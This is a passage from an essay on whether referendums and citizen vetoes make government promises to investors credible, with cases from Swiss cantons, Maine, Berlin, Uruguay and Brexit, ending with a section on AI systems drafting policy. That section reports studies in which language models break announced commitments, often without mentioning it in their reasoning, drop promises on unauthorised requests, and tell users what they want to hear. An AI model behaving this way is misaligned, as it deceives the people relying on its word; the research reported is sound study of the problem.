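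Hug describes groups that can call a referendum as fire alarms because they alert voters when politicians stray from what voters want. Politicians therefore have a reason to strike deals with these groups to avoid a vote. A company that belongs to a large trade association may gain a lot from this. A foreign company with one plant and no allies gains much less, even though the constitution gives both the same right to seek 50,000 supporters for a referendum.

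### Votes on large projects

The cantons go further than the national government by letting voters block individual spending projects. *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* (Feld and Matsusaka 2002) compares all 26 cantons from 1980 to 1998. In 1996, 17 of them required a popular vote on any new project above a cost threshold, which ranged from 150,000 to 25 million Swiss francs. That year, voters in Schaffhausen rejected a bond issue of 34 million francs for new buildings at a psychiatric centre.

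In the article's model, such a vote may hold spending down without giving voters what they want. Suppose voters would like to spend 10 million on a project and the government wants to spend 30 million. If voters say no, the canton spends nothing. Voters find spending 20 million as bad as spending nothing, because both are 10 million away from what they want. They will therefore accept anything up to 20 million, and the government proposes 20 million. If opponents must first organise a petition, and doing so is as bad for them as 3 million of excess spending, the government can propose 23 million.

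With an initiative, voters can write their own law. If launching one costs them as much as 4 million of excess spending, the government cannot spend more than 14 million without provoking one. A mandatory vote would then not restrain spending any further. Feld and Matsusaka therefore expected mandatory votes to matter most where initiatives were difficult to launch.

Their results fit this well. After controlling for income, federal aid, population, age, unemployment and language, they estimated the effect of a mandatory referendum on annual spending, in francs per person, as

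1,259 − 43*T* − 1,944*S* + 53*TS*

where *T* is the cost in millions of francs above which a project needs a vote, and *S* is the number of signatures needed for an initiative, as a percentage of the population. Average spending was 7,232 francs per person. As a share of that average, the formula implies these reductions:

| Projects need a vote above | *S* = 0.7% | *S* = 1.4% | *S* = 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
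| 0.5 million francs | 1% | 20% | 39% |
| 2.5 million francs | 2% | 19% | 37% |
| 15 million francs | 3% | 14% | 25% |

The middle cell, 19 per cent, is for a canton with typical rules. The effects in the first column are too small to distinguish from zero.

A 19 per cent reduction in spending is large for a vote that the government usually wins. Voters approved 86 per cent of the 461 projects put to mandatory referendums. They approved only 53 per cent of the 90 that opponents had challenged by petition, as one would expect if people mostly petition against unpopular projects. Much lower spending despite frequent approval suggests that governments hold back in advance, and that they do not simply split a large project into several small ones to escape the vote.

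But voters in some cantons may dislike public spending and so choose both frugal politicians and strict referendum rules. Feld and Matsusaka tried to address this in two ways. Controlling for the strength of left-wing parties changed the estimated effect little, and using each canton's rules from ten years earlier to predict its current ones made it larger. Neither method rules out the influence of a frugal local culture that has lasted for decades. Later estimates that compare cantons with their own past are smaller, but in the same direction.

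Spending in a canton also changes slowly, so 19 years of data from one canton contain much less information than data from 19 separate cantons would. In a simpler version of the regression, allowing for this made the margins of error about ten times wider. The estimated effect of mandatory votes was still statistically significant where the spending threshold for a vote was 10 million francs or less, but the separate effect of initiatives was not.

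### Votes on borrowing

Feld and Matsusaka also cite studies of votes on public debt. Feld and Kirchgässner (1999) found that these votes reduce borrowing and spending in Swiss municipalities. Bohn and Inman (1996) and Kiewiet and Szakaly (1996) found that such votes restrict borrowing by American states. *Sustainable Fiscal Policy in a Federal System* (2022), which examines spending, revenue and deficits in the Swiss cantons, treats such findings as evidence that direct democracy is associated with sounder public finances.

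Sounder finances help lenders, because a government that owes less has less to gain from defaulting. But a vote on new borrowing does not commit anyone to repay old debt. Voters who refuse a loan or a tax may even leave the government unable to pay its lenders, just as an extra chamber can. Kiewiet and Szakaly's evidence concerns guaranteed debt, which the state itself promises to repay, and a state that cannot get approval for it might borrow in some other form.

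The interest rate on this debt, or its credit rating, would be a better guide to credibility than the amount owed. Suppose two cantons each owe 1,000 francs per person and differ only in that one holds votes on borrowing. If lenders charged the canton with votes a lower interest rate, the votes would seem to have made its promises more believable. The studies of borrowing described here measure how much governments owe, so they cannot be used to make this comparison.

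### Lower spending is not steadier spending

These Swiss and American studies measure how much governments spend, collect or borrow. None measures policy volatility or credibility, and a government can spend less without becoming more predictable.

Suppose a canton spends 100 a year on ordinary business and another 20 on a large project every fourth year. Its spending averages 105 a year, and a construction company knows when the work will come. Now suppose voters must approve each project and do so half the time. The veto lowers average spending to 102.5 but makes the budget harder to predict, because the company no longer knows whether the project will go ahead in the fourth year.

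Citizen vetoes could instead make spending steadier if the government used to start projects on a whim before elections, because voters might block the worst of them. In theory, either effect could be larger.

The results on initiatives are another reason not to treat low spending as a sign of credibility. Initiatives should make investors less confident and citizen vetoes should make them more confident, yet both seem to reduce spending in the cantons.

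Researchers could test this directly by calculating policy volatility for each canton, as Fatás and Mihov did for countries, and comparing cantons with and without mandatory votes. They would need to remove the effect of the business cycle and watch for large projects, which make a small canton's spending jump even when people have expected them for years. They could also use taxes instead of spending, since taxes are closer to what the company with the plant cares about.

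Comparing countries is harder. Hug and Tsebelis gathered information on referendum procedures around the world, compared it with existing research on the effects of referendums, and concluded that the evidence largely supported their predictions. Seven years later, Hug was much more cautious and called both the theory and the evidence on whether referendums lead to better decisions very weak. Most comparative research had looked only at countries with referendums, so it had no purely representative governments for comparison. Hug names three studies from 2006 and 2007 as among the first to fill this gap, and says they partly agree with the findings from cantons and states.

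Another obstacle is that countries rarely adopt only one kind of popular vote. In the early 1990s, according to figures that Hug quotes, only 6 of 161 countries had constitutions that let citizens propose laws or constitutional changes, and five of those six also let citizens demand a vote on measures that parliament had passed. If policy in those five were unusually steady or erratic, nobody could tell which power was responsible. More countries have adopted referendums since then, which should make the comparison easier.

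This evidence matters most to the argument that citizen vetoes make policy commitments credible. Without it, the argument rests mainly on Tsebelis's result that an extra veto player cannot enlarge the set of possible policy changes. That result is a sound reason to expect fewer changes where voters have a veto, but it does not establish how many fewer, or whether the blocked changes would have broken promises.

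### A tax reform that needed two votes

In 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a reform of company taxes. The Social Democrats collected signatures against it, and voters rejected it in February 2017. Parliament passed a revised version in 2018, which voters accepted in May 2019.

The old law stayed in force during the 27 months between the two votes. It allowed cantons to offer special low tax rates to holding companies and some other multinationals. The reform was meant to abolish these rates, because the European Union and other governments objected to them, and to give companies new tax breaks in return. Any measure of volatility based on the tax law would therefore count these months as perfectly stable.

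But companies could hardly rely on the old rates for a plant that would take 20 years to pay for itself. The citizen veto had preserved the policy without making it credible. Foreign pressure continued and parliament was already working on a replacement, so almost everybody expected the policy to end. Companies therefore didn't know what rates they would pay later, and under Pindyck's theory a company should wait when it faces that uncertainty.

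SGI's *Do citizens have the opportunity to take binding political decisions when they want to do so?* reports that many voters in 2017 followed the rule "when in doubt vote no", and tended to reject the reform if they felt uncertain or poorly informed. This habit gives investors some protection against complicated changes, even when voters do not intend to protect them, but it is equally likely to block a complicated improvement. It would do little for the company with the plant, because a tax on a foreign factory is easy to understand.

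The version that passed in 2019 combined the tax reform with extra money for old-age pensions. Hug mentions an argument by Baurmann and Kliemt that representatives can strike such bargains across issues more easily than a whole electorate can. The Swiss case suggests that parliament can make the bargain and voters can then approve it. Some groups on both the left and the right still opposed the law. One drawback for investors is that a government could hide a broken promise inside a package that voters like for other reasons.

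### Chile's rejected constitution

In September 2022 Chilean voters rejected a draft constitution, and they later rejected a second. According to *Cases of Failed Amendments*, politicians had expected both to pass easily, and politicians in Italy had expected the same of a constitutional amendment that voters there rejected. These wrong predictions are good evidence that voters can be an independent veto player, because a referendum does little to constrain a government that can always predict approval.

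The peso and Chilean shares rose when trading opened after the first vote. Investors evidently preferred the existing constitution to the draft. The rise does not show that they valued the voters' power to reject it, since share prices would also have risen if an unelected body had rejected the draft. Voters had also helped to create the uncertainty by choosing in a 2020 referendum to have a new constitution written.

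Even a precise figure for the rise would be a poor measure of what the veto was worth. Suppose Chilean shares would be worth 100 under the old constitution and 80 under the draft, and investors see a 70 per cent chance of rejection. Before the vote, the shares trade at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94. When voters reject the draft, the price rises by 6. But if the draft could have taken effect without a vote, the shares would have been at 80, so the veto was already adding 14 before the vote. If investors had been certain of rejection, the veto would have added the full 20 before the vote, and the price would not have moved afterwards.

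## Do voters keep the promises that governments make to investors?

Chile's voters kept an old constitution in force, but voters can also overturn policies that companies relied on when they invested. They can do this through a popular initiative but not through a citizen veto, which only blocks proposals. The investor's loss then depends largely on what courts and parliaments do after the vote.

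### A vague instruction from Swiss voters

On 9 February 2014, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters accepted an initiative to limit immigration. The close result surprised most people. The new constitutional article required annual quotas within three years, but *The Swiss Mass Immigration Initiative* (Abberger, Dibiasi and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that its wording was vague and its consequences largely unknown. Quotas would have breached Switzerland's agreement with the European Union on the free movement of people, and several other agreements depended on that one. Companies no longer knew whether they could hire EU workers as planned, or sell to the EU from the factories they had built to do so.

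The surprise helped researchers, because companies that expect a result may change their investment before the vote. Dibiasi, Abberger and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of policy uncertainty on investment*, combined data on individual companies from 2009 to 2015 with two special surveys. An earlier version, *The Effect of Policy Uncertainty on Investment Plans* (Abberger, Dibiasi and colleagues, 2016), compared companies that said the vote had made them more uncertain with companies that reported no such increase, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

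The uncertain companies cut their investment plans, and Abberger and colleagues found the cuts mainly among those that considered their investments largely irreversible. These companies put off expanding their capacity but went on replacing old equipment. Pindyck's theory of waiting predicts this pattern. If the vote had only made managers gloomy, they would probably also have cut investments they could reverse.

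But the companies that felt uncertain may also have expected real harm. A company that depends on foreign engineers has good reason not to expand if it expects to be unable to hire them, even if it is certain what the policy will be. The final year of the data is also harder to interpret, because the franc jumped in January 2015 when the Swiss National Bank stopped holding it down. The jump hurt exporters, who also had the most to fear from a dispute with the EU. Plans reported before then do not have this problem.

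The change that companies had feared for almost three years never came. In December 2016 parliament passed a law that gave registered jobseekers in Switzerland an advantage in some occupations but set no quotas, and the agreements with the EU survived. In 2020 about 62 per cent of voters rejected an initiative to end free movement. Parliament protected companies by barely carrying out what voters had decided, and companies could hardly have counted on that in 2014.

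### A power line through Maine

In Maine, the vote came after construction had started. The New England Clean Energy Connect is a power line that brings electricity from Quebec through Maine to Massachusetts. A utility applied to Maine's regulators for a certificate in September 2017. The regulators held many days of hearings, received more than a thousand public comments and unanimously approved the line in May 2019. The state's highest court upheld their decision in March 2020. The US Department of Energy issued the project's last permit on 14 January 2021, and construction began four days later.

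Opponents had already tried to bring about a popular vote, but in 2020 the court stopped their initiative because it would have overturned the regulators' decision in a particular case, and deciding cases is a job for judges. Opponents then drafted a more general law and began collecting signatures on 30 October 2020, eleven weeks before construction started. The new law banned large power lines in the region that the route crossed and required the legislature's approval for others. It applied to any line on which construction had not begun by 16 September 2020. The law did not name the project but covered it, because construction started four months after that date.

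On 2 November 2021, 59 per cent of voters approved the law. By then the developer had spent nearly $450 million, or 43 per cent of the expected cost, and had cleared about 124 miles of the main line's route. It sued the day after the vote, but a lower court refused to suspend the law, and work on the line stopped.

The case depended on vested rights, which are rights acquired so firmly under existing law that lawmakers may not take them away by changing the law later. The state argued that judges had invented this protection and that citizens, acting as lawmakers, could set it aside. Writing for the court in *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks and Lands*, Chief Justice Stanfill (2022) disagreed. The ruling traces the protection to Maine's constitution and to an 1823 case in which the court refused to let a new law deprive landowners of their titles. The same limits apply whether citizens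 or the legislature make the law. The initiative therefore could not stop the line if the developer, relying in good faith on its certificate, had done substantial construction before voters enacted the law. The court sent the case back for a trial on that point.

In April 2023 a jury found that the developer had vested rights. Construction resumed that summer and the line went into service in January 2026. It cost about $1.5 billion, up from just over $1 billion expected at the time of the vote, though inflation would have raised the cost anyway.

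One of the developer's lawyers wrote in the National Law Review article *Due Process, Retroactive Laws, and Vested Rights in Development Projects* that the case settled that a state cannot take away a permit after its holder has spent large sums relying on it. The court's decision was somewhat narrower. Stanfill also noted that no permit is automatically exempt from retroactive laws, and the developer had to show that it had built a great deal in good faith.

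A vested rights rule gives companies a reason to build quickly before a vote, whereas Pindyck's theory suggests that they should wait. A company that waits has nothing to protect if it loses the vote, while one that has started building may be able to finish. The requirement of good faith is meant to limit this rush to build, but the developer in this case started building while opponents were openly collecting signatures, and still won.

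It is also debatable who broke a promise to whom. Regulators had approved the line, but Maine's public had never voted on it. One stretch needed a new 53-mile corridor through commercial forest, crossing hundreds of wetlands, streams and wildlife habitats. Many voters could reasonably have thought they were correcting a bad decision. But energy companies with competing power plants paid for much of the campaign against the line. One of them, NextEra, had fought the certificate in court and later joined the state's side in the lawsuit. This fits Tsebelis's warning that groups able to pay for signatures would choose the questions put to voters.

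### Berlin's landlords

In September 2021, Berliners voted to ask the city's government to take large landlords' housing into public ownership. The proposal covered profit-seeking companies with more than 3,000 flats. Some of those flats had belonged to the city until 2004, when it sold a housing company with about 65,000 flats to private investors.

The vote was not legally binding, and two successive city governments did little to carry it out. In the article *Pünktlich zum Wahlkampfauftakt startete eine Beispiellose Kampagne gegen die Vergesellschaftung von Wohnungen* (2026), the city's tenants' association, Berliner Mieterverein, complains that in five years the governments appointed an expert commission and passed a framework law of doubtful value, but did not transfer a single flat. The campaigners have since drafted their own law and plan a second initiative, which would be binding.

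The threat became much more serious in September 2026, when the left-wing party Die Linke won the city's election. Shares in Vonovia, the largest landlord affected, fell markedly the next day, according to n-tv's *Vonovia-Aktien sacken nach Sieg der Berliner Linken deutlich ab* (2026). On 17 October Die Linke, the Greens and the Social Democrats agreed on a plan, although the Social Democrats had campaigned against the idea.

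Under the plan reported by the news agency dpa-AFX on Börse Online, companies with more than 10,000 flats in Berlin would keep 10,000 and give up the rest, a total of about 160,000 flats. Cooperatives and non-profit landlords are exempt, and so is any building finished after 1 January 2021. The parties intend to present a bill in mid-2028. The law would take effect only a year after it passed, so that the constitutional court could review it first. Compensation would total at most €16 billion, or €100,000 per flat.

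At that price, Vonovia would lose €8.4 billion on 120,000 flats, or €70,000 each, according to Novara Media's *Berlin’s Plan to Take Back Homes Will Cost Europe’s Biggest Landlord £7bn* (2026). That implies a market value of about €170,000 per flat, with compensation roughly 40 per cent lower. If the other landlords' flats are worth about the same, all 160,000 would cost around €27 billion at market prices. Vonovia's chief executive called the plan "unconstitutional".

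It is not clear that this would break a promise. Article 15 of Germany's constitution allows the state to take land, natural resources and means of production into common ownership through a law that also sets the compensation. It does not mention housing, so the plan has to treat the flats as part of the land they stand on. No government has ever used the article, but it has been in the constitution since 1949, so everyone who bought flats in Berlin could have known about it. The article doesn't explicitly require the state to pay the full market price, so the courts will have to decide how much compensation is enough.

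The federal government may stop the plan before the courts do. On 2 July, the parties in the national coalition agreed to bar states from taking over private rental housing, so as not to endanger private housebuilding, according to Gerhardt's *Jetzt oder nie. Die Vergesellschaftung großer privater Wohnungsbestände in Berlin als Tagesaufgabe* (2026). Bavaria had asked for a milder federal law guaranteeing owners immediate compensation equal to their loss, but withdrew its motion after the coalition's decision. The coalition is divided, however. When the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, prepared a bill in October, some Social Democrats in the federal parliament objected, according to n-tv's *Dobrindts geplanter Enteignungsstopp bringt SPD-Mietrechtexperten auf* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Ministerium* (2026) reported the same day that his ministry acknowledged it was entering new legal territory.

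In late 2026, the landlords still own all their flats but do not know whether they will own them in 2030. The fall in Vonovia's share price is good evidence that shareholders expect to lose money, but it does not show that anybody is building fewer homes.

Builders may be safe, because the plan exempts everything finished since 2021. The city faces the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. If it takes the old flats cheaply, they will still be there, but companies might stop building new ones. Builders have to decide whether they believe the city will do this only once. The parties can write a cut-off date into the law, but a later majority could move it to include today's new flats once they are old.

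### Refusals and long negotiations

Voters sometimes protect a promise that other citizens want to break. In October 2024 Uruguay voted on a constitutional amendment proposed by trade unions and other groups. It would have abolished the private pension accounts introduced in 1996 and moved the savings, more than $20 billion, to the state. It would also have lowered the retirement age from 65 to 60 and tied the minimum pension to the minimum wage. Investors feared the seizure of the savings and the cost to the budget. The amendment needed a majority and failed, with about 39 per cent of the vote.

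Well over a million voters had money in these accounts, which gave them a reason to be careful. Some may have cared more about the cost of earlier retirement, so the result is not purely a vote for keeping promises. Still, it fits the condition that the veto player must want the promise kept. A foreign company could not expect a million voters to have a stake in its plant.

Uruguayans had been less protective of investors in 2004, when they used the same procedure to reserve water services for the state. Nearly two thirds voted in favor, even though private companies already held concessions. The amendment limited compensation for these companies to the investment they had not yet recovered and excluded lost profits.

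Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU had larger effects. The government, rather than citizens, called this vote, but voters again rejected an existing policy without choosing a replacement. Companies that had built factories in Britain to supply the European market had to wait four and a half years, until December 2020, to learn the terms of the new trade agreement.

Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated that by 2025 investment in Britain was 12 to 18 per cent lower than it would have been without the vote to leave the EU. They used both comparisons with other countries and a regular survey of British companies, and found that the damage to the economy accumulated gradually. Because the estimate includes the effects of weaker demand, new trade barriers and managers' lost time, it overstates the effect of uncertainty alone. We also can't infer from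 it how much investment would have fallen if the government had announced the final terms the morning after the vote.

### Data centres, and how typical these cases are

A vote against an industry does not necessarily break a promise. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

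These measures restrict construction in different ways, and the differences matter more for credibility than the number of defeats. If a town bans future data centres, a company may lose the money it spent on plans and perhaps on land, but nobody had promised it a permit. If voters cancel a permit after the company has poured the foundations, they do what Maine's voters tried to do to the power line. A third kind of measure gives citizens a veto by requiring the town council to ask voters before approving the next project. Counting all of these as losses for the industry therefore doesn't show how many promises were broken.

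The November measures come from a full list of that day's ballot measures on the subject, but the other cases are here because they are famous, and they became famous because the stakes were high or the result was a surprise. These famous cases prove that voters can put investments at risk, but not how often this happens. Switzerland's record gives a rough upper limit for one country. Its voters have accepted only about 25 national initiatives since 1848, and most of those had little to do with investors.

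Even a complete list of successful initiatives would miss some of the effect, because a government may break a promise itself to head off an initiative, or a company may never invest because it fears one. To judge whether initiatives make promises less safe overall, researchers would also need to know how often legislatures break promises when there is no initiative. The American tariffs since 2025 are a reason not to assume that this never happens.

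### What limited the damage

| Vote | What people had relied on | What has protected them | What it cost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2014 | Agreements with the EU | A parliament that set no quotas | Almost three years of uncertainty |
| Maine, 2021 | A certificate to build | The courts | A delay of nearly two years |
| Berlin, 2021 | Ownership of rented flats | A vote that wasn't binding | A fall in share prices, and possibly the flats |
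| Uruguay, 2024 | Private pension accounts | The voters | Months of uncertainty |
| Britain, 2016 | Membership of the EU's single market | Little, for companies | 12–18 per cent less investment by 2025 |

Courts gave the strongest protection, but only after a long delay and only to a developer who had already built a great deal. Vested rights would probably let the company in the plant example finish a half-built plant, but they would not guarantee it the promised tax rate, because a company does not normally acquire a right to keep paying the same tax on future earnings.

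Compensation works differently, since it lets voters change their minds but makes them pay for it. Suppose that voters might seize the finished plant, which is worth 150 to the company and cost 100 to build, and let *p* be the probability that they do. The company's expected return depends on what it gets back:

| Compensation | Expected return | The company builds if |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 − 150*p* | *p* is below one third |
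| 60 per cent of the plant's value, as planned in Berlin | 150 − 60*p* | *p* is below five sixths |
| The cost of construction, as in Uruguay's water amendment | 150 − 50*p* | *p* is below 1 |
| Full value | 150 | Always |

Even partial compensation makes a large difference, and it should also lower *p*, because voters gain less from a seizure they have to pay for. The figures leave out the years a company may spend in court before it receives anything. They also depend on voters honouring the compensation rule, which is itself a promise they could break. Even a constitution can leave the amount open to dispute, as Berlin's landlords are now finding.

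A new policy can include protection for existing projects. When Britain left the EU, the withdrawal agreement let people who had already moved between Britain and the EU keep their right to stay, but it gave companies no comparable right to go on trading as before. Berlin's plan reverses the usual approach by protecting new buildings and taking old ones. That may be enough to keep construction going, but it does nothing for people who relied on the old policy.

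How far courts can protect investors depends on what kind of law citizens can propose. In Maine, citizens can initiate ordinary laws, which rank below the state constitution, so the developer could win. A Berlin initiative would likewise rank below the federal constitution. Swiss national initiatives amend the constitution, as Uruguay's did in 2004 and would have done in 2024, so judges there have little or no legal basis for overruling voters. Investors in those countries have to hope that voters reject such initiatives, as they did in Uruguay in 2024, or that parliament carries out approved ones mildly.

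## Would an AI that drafts policy have a commitment problem?

Some governments have recently begun using AI systems for part of the drafting of policies that investors have to trust. The commitment problem remains, because it doesn't depend on the drafter having an election to win or friends to reward. An AI has neither, which removes two familiar reasons for breaking promises, but AI drafting also creates new ways for a policy to change after people have relied on it.

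### Who drafts and who decides

The United Arab Emirates has especially ambitious plans for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet set up an office to build an AI system that connects the country's laws with court rulings and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will "regularly suggest updates" to legislation, speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent and turn static laws into "living, responsive regulations". The government's later white paper proposes that AI assist legislators while people decide at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

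Al Bayan reported on 20 November that the government was still developing the system and aimed to offer it to public bodies and legislators in 2027 (مريم الحمادي, 2026). The system will propose drafts for specialists to review.

In the United States, AI drafting concerns the rules that federal agencies write under laws passed by Congress. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to write rules. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not published.

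In the summer of 2025, DOGE, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development an AI deregulation tool called SweetREX. The slides and instructions, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), say that agency teams "make all the decisions" but tell staff to treat the AI's proposed deletions as "the default case". Employees had to write three or four sentences of justification to keep a section the AI had marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section it had marked as necessary.

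FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reported that it was unclear whether HUD had used the tool to write or rescind any rules. DOGE reportedly used the same tool to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. Other agencies are using or testing AI mainly to sort public comments on proposed rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, which summarises a Bloomberg Law report.

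In all of these cases, people still have to give the text legal force. The HUD instructions show that people can make the final decision and still face pressure to agree with the AI.

### Why a perfect drafter could still renege

Suppose an AI drafter aims only at the public good, looks far ahead and forecasts without error. Economists have studied such a policymaker for decades as the planner in many of their models. Kydland and Prescott showed that this planner still breaks promises if it chooses the best policy anew in each period.

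An AI that recommends a low tax before the company builds its plant may therefore recommend a high one afterwards. A more competent AI might make the problem worse by helping the government work out how much it can take from each company.

A far-sighted AI would also consider the plants that other companies will refuse to build if it recommends the higher tax. But the Stuart kings had a similar reason to protect their credit, and they still failed to pay lenders when they were short of money.

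Estimates differ on how much harm a perfect planner would do by choosing afresh. In the model of *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), such a planner is tempted to use inflation to support the financial system, and the loss is equivalent to 0.07 per cent of consumption. Limits on the planner are most valuable in a crisis, when the temptation is greatest. *On the unimportance of commitment for monetary policy* (2023) presents a model in which a planner that cannot commit does as well as one that can. It also lists earlier estimates in which the lack of commitment does as much harm as permanently keeping inflation between 0.3 and 4 percentage points away from its target. These figures all come from models of central banks, so they are of little use for judging the harm to a company that could lose a plant.

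A commitment problem arises only where people act on what they expect a policy to be. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) contrasts two ways of setting interest rates. If policy works only through surprises, no announcement shapes people's expectations, so there is no promise to break. If a central bank announces future rates to influence people today, the problem does arise. By the same reasoning, an AI that corrects cross-references in old laws needs no way to commit, but one that drafts electricity charges for the next 20 years does.

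### New instructions

An AI's recommendations can also change because somebody changes its instructions. SweetREX's prompt was more than 8,000 words long, and DOGE described it as "enforcing" an executive order by President Trump. It listed nine criteria for deleting rules, including whether a rule unduly burdens small businesses. Another president could sign a different order, and staff could replace the criteria in an afternoon.

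Editing an AI's prompt changes only its drafts. The agency must still follow the legal steps for changing a rule, and a court can overturn the result. But the AI itself is unlikely to resist much. Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), notes that language models generally do as they are told and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Like a second chamber run by the governing party, an obedient drafter has an *a* close to 1, so it gives investors almost no extra protection.

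### A new model is like a new government

Even if nobody changes the instructions, a new model may judge the same policy differently than the old model did. Governments change too, but models may change more often.

Suppose the plant has to run for 20 years, and a tax rise at any time costs the company the full 100. A new government arrives every four years and keeps the low tax with probability 0.9. The low tax survives all five changes with probability 0.59, so the company's expected return is 109 and it builds the plant. Now suppose that a new model arrives every year and keeps the low tax with probability 0.95. The low tax survives all 20 changes with probability 0.36, and the expected return falls to 86. Each new model is half as likely as a new government to reverse the policy, but there are four times as many of them. The second case assumes that officials enact whatever the new model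 drafts.

The closest evidence on how models differ comes from an experiment on much smaller promises. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 1,440 scripted office chats. An AI assistant in each chat had promised a colleague to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final. In most of the chats, somebody then tried to cancel the promise. Only that colleague, or somebody with the colleague's or the operator's authority, was entitled to cancel it. Half of the chats included a written policy explaining this rule.

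The table shows two kinds of error for four of the models, first without the written policy and then with it:

| Model | Carried out a promise after a valid cancellation | Dropped a promise after somebody without the right cancelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% |

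Without the policy, the two Qwen models erred in opposite directions, even though they come from the same family. If an office had switched from the smaller model to the larger one, its assistant would have become much better at accepting valid cancellations but much worse at resisting invalid ones. Forgetting explains part of the larger model's trouble with invalid cancellations, since it also dropped 31 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled.

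Without a written policy, the larger Qwen model dropped the promise in 97 per cent of runs after the colleague's manager directly cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so every time. Wei and colleagues do not count this as an error, because without a policy it is unclear whether a manager may cancel. For an investor, though, this is the most worrying result, because a company that relies on a government's AI is in a similar position to the colleague, with the government as the manager.

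Models also differ in how seriously they take announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games over ten rounds, and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final action. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. A model's successor might therefore ignore a policy announcement that its predecessor would have honoured, though the experiment did not test replacing one model with another.

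A promise can still be worth something even if whoever made it may be replaced. *Imperfect Credibility versus No Credibility of Optimal Monetary Policy* (2020) compares a central bank that never commits with one that has a small chance of keeping its promises. After a shock, inflation initially jumps by 4.9 under the bank that never commits but by only 2.5 under the other, even at the lowest chance of keeping promises that the paper compares. So a slightly credible promise can help a lot when people can adjust their expectations partway. But the company with the plant must either build or not build, so it needs at least an even chance that the low tax will survive.

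### When revising a rule costs almost nothing

Many old rules survive because writing new ones takes so long that officials can't revise everything they would like to change. DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the work on each section of a regulation from 30 hours to 1.2. At that rate, the same staff could revise 25 sections in the time they used to spend on one. The estimate is doubtful. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about reviewing public comments were "wildly incorrect".

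When drafting takes little effort, it is easier to keep trying proposals until one passes, even though the set of proposals that veto players would accept stays the same. The company's tax might have survived partly because nobody had bothered to write an acceptable alternative.

Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says in the firm's *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* that clients can expect "faster, more data-driven regulatory shifts" in the UAE. But the white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". Frequent changes also need not hurt investors if they are predictable, as when a charge rises with inflation every month.

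Human reviewers can slow policy drafting down. Ascher argues that agencies should produce only as much AI text as their staff can properly check. An agency that followed this advice would lose some of the speed that made AI attractive but be less likely to change a rule without noticing who had relied on it.

### Could an AI be more reliable than a government?

An AI's designers could tell it to weigh the harm that changing a policy does to people who relied on it. Suppose the extra 100 in tax is worth 130 to the public in an ordinary year and 250 in an emergency, and the AI counts the company's loss of 100 as 200. It then recommends the higher tax only in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is 10 per cent, the company's expected return is 140, so it builds. This approach would also be less rigid than a fixed tax.

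But this weight is itself a promise that could be broken. Once the plant is built, somebody could tell the AI to count the company's loss as only 100, and it would then recommend the higher tax in ordinary years as well. If the company thinks the chance of this is above about 44 per cent, it won't build. The weight therefore needs its own protection, such as a law that the government cannot change alone.

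A published rule has the same weakness, but outsiders can at least see when somebody changes it. Al Hammadi has said that the UAE's model contains principles "that we cannot compromise", including rules for human accountability, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*. The people who put these principles into the model can presumably remove them.

Some evidence suggests that written rules work while they are in force. In the office experiment, the policy raised gpt-6.1-sol's overall accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. It helped gpt-6-luna less, and made that model more likely to carry out promises that had been validly cancelled. When gpt-6-luna also kept a list of its open promises, its accuracy rose from 49 to 83 per cent. A government could similarly give its AI a public register of the policies people have been told they can rely on.

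Without such instructions, models do not reliably treat a promise as binding. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, such as deciding how many fish to take from a shared lake. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This is weak evidence about AI drafters, because the researchers assigned the announcements to the models and the games had no penalty for ignoring them. Many of the models are also more than a year old.

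An AI might still have one advantage over a minister, in that a company could test it before investing. The company could describe a finished plant to the AI and see whether it recommends a higher tax. A minister asked the same question has every reason to give a reassuring answer. For the test to be useful, the company would need the same model and instructions that the government will use later. It would also have to repeat the question because, as Ascher points out, a model may answer differently at different times.

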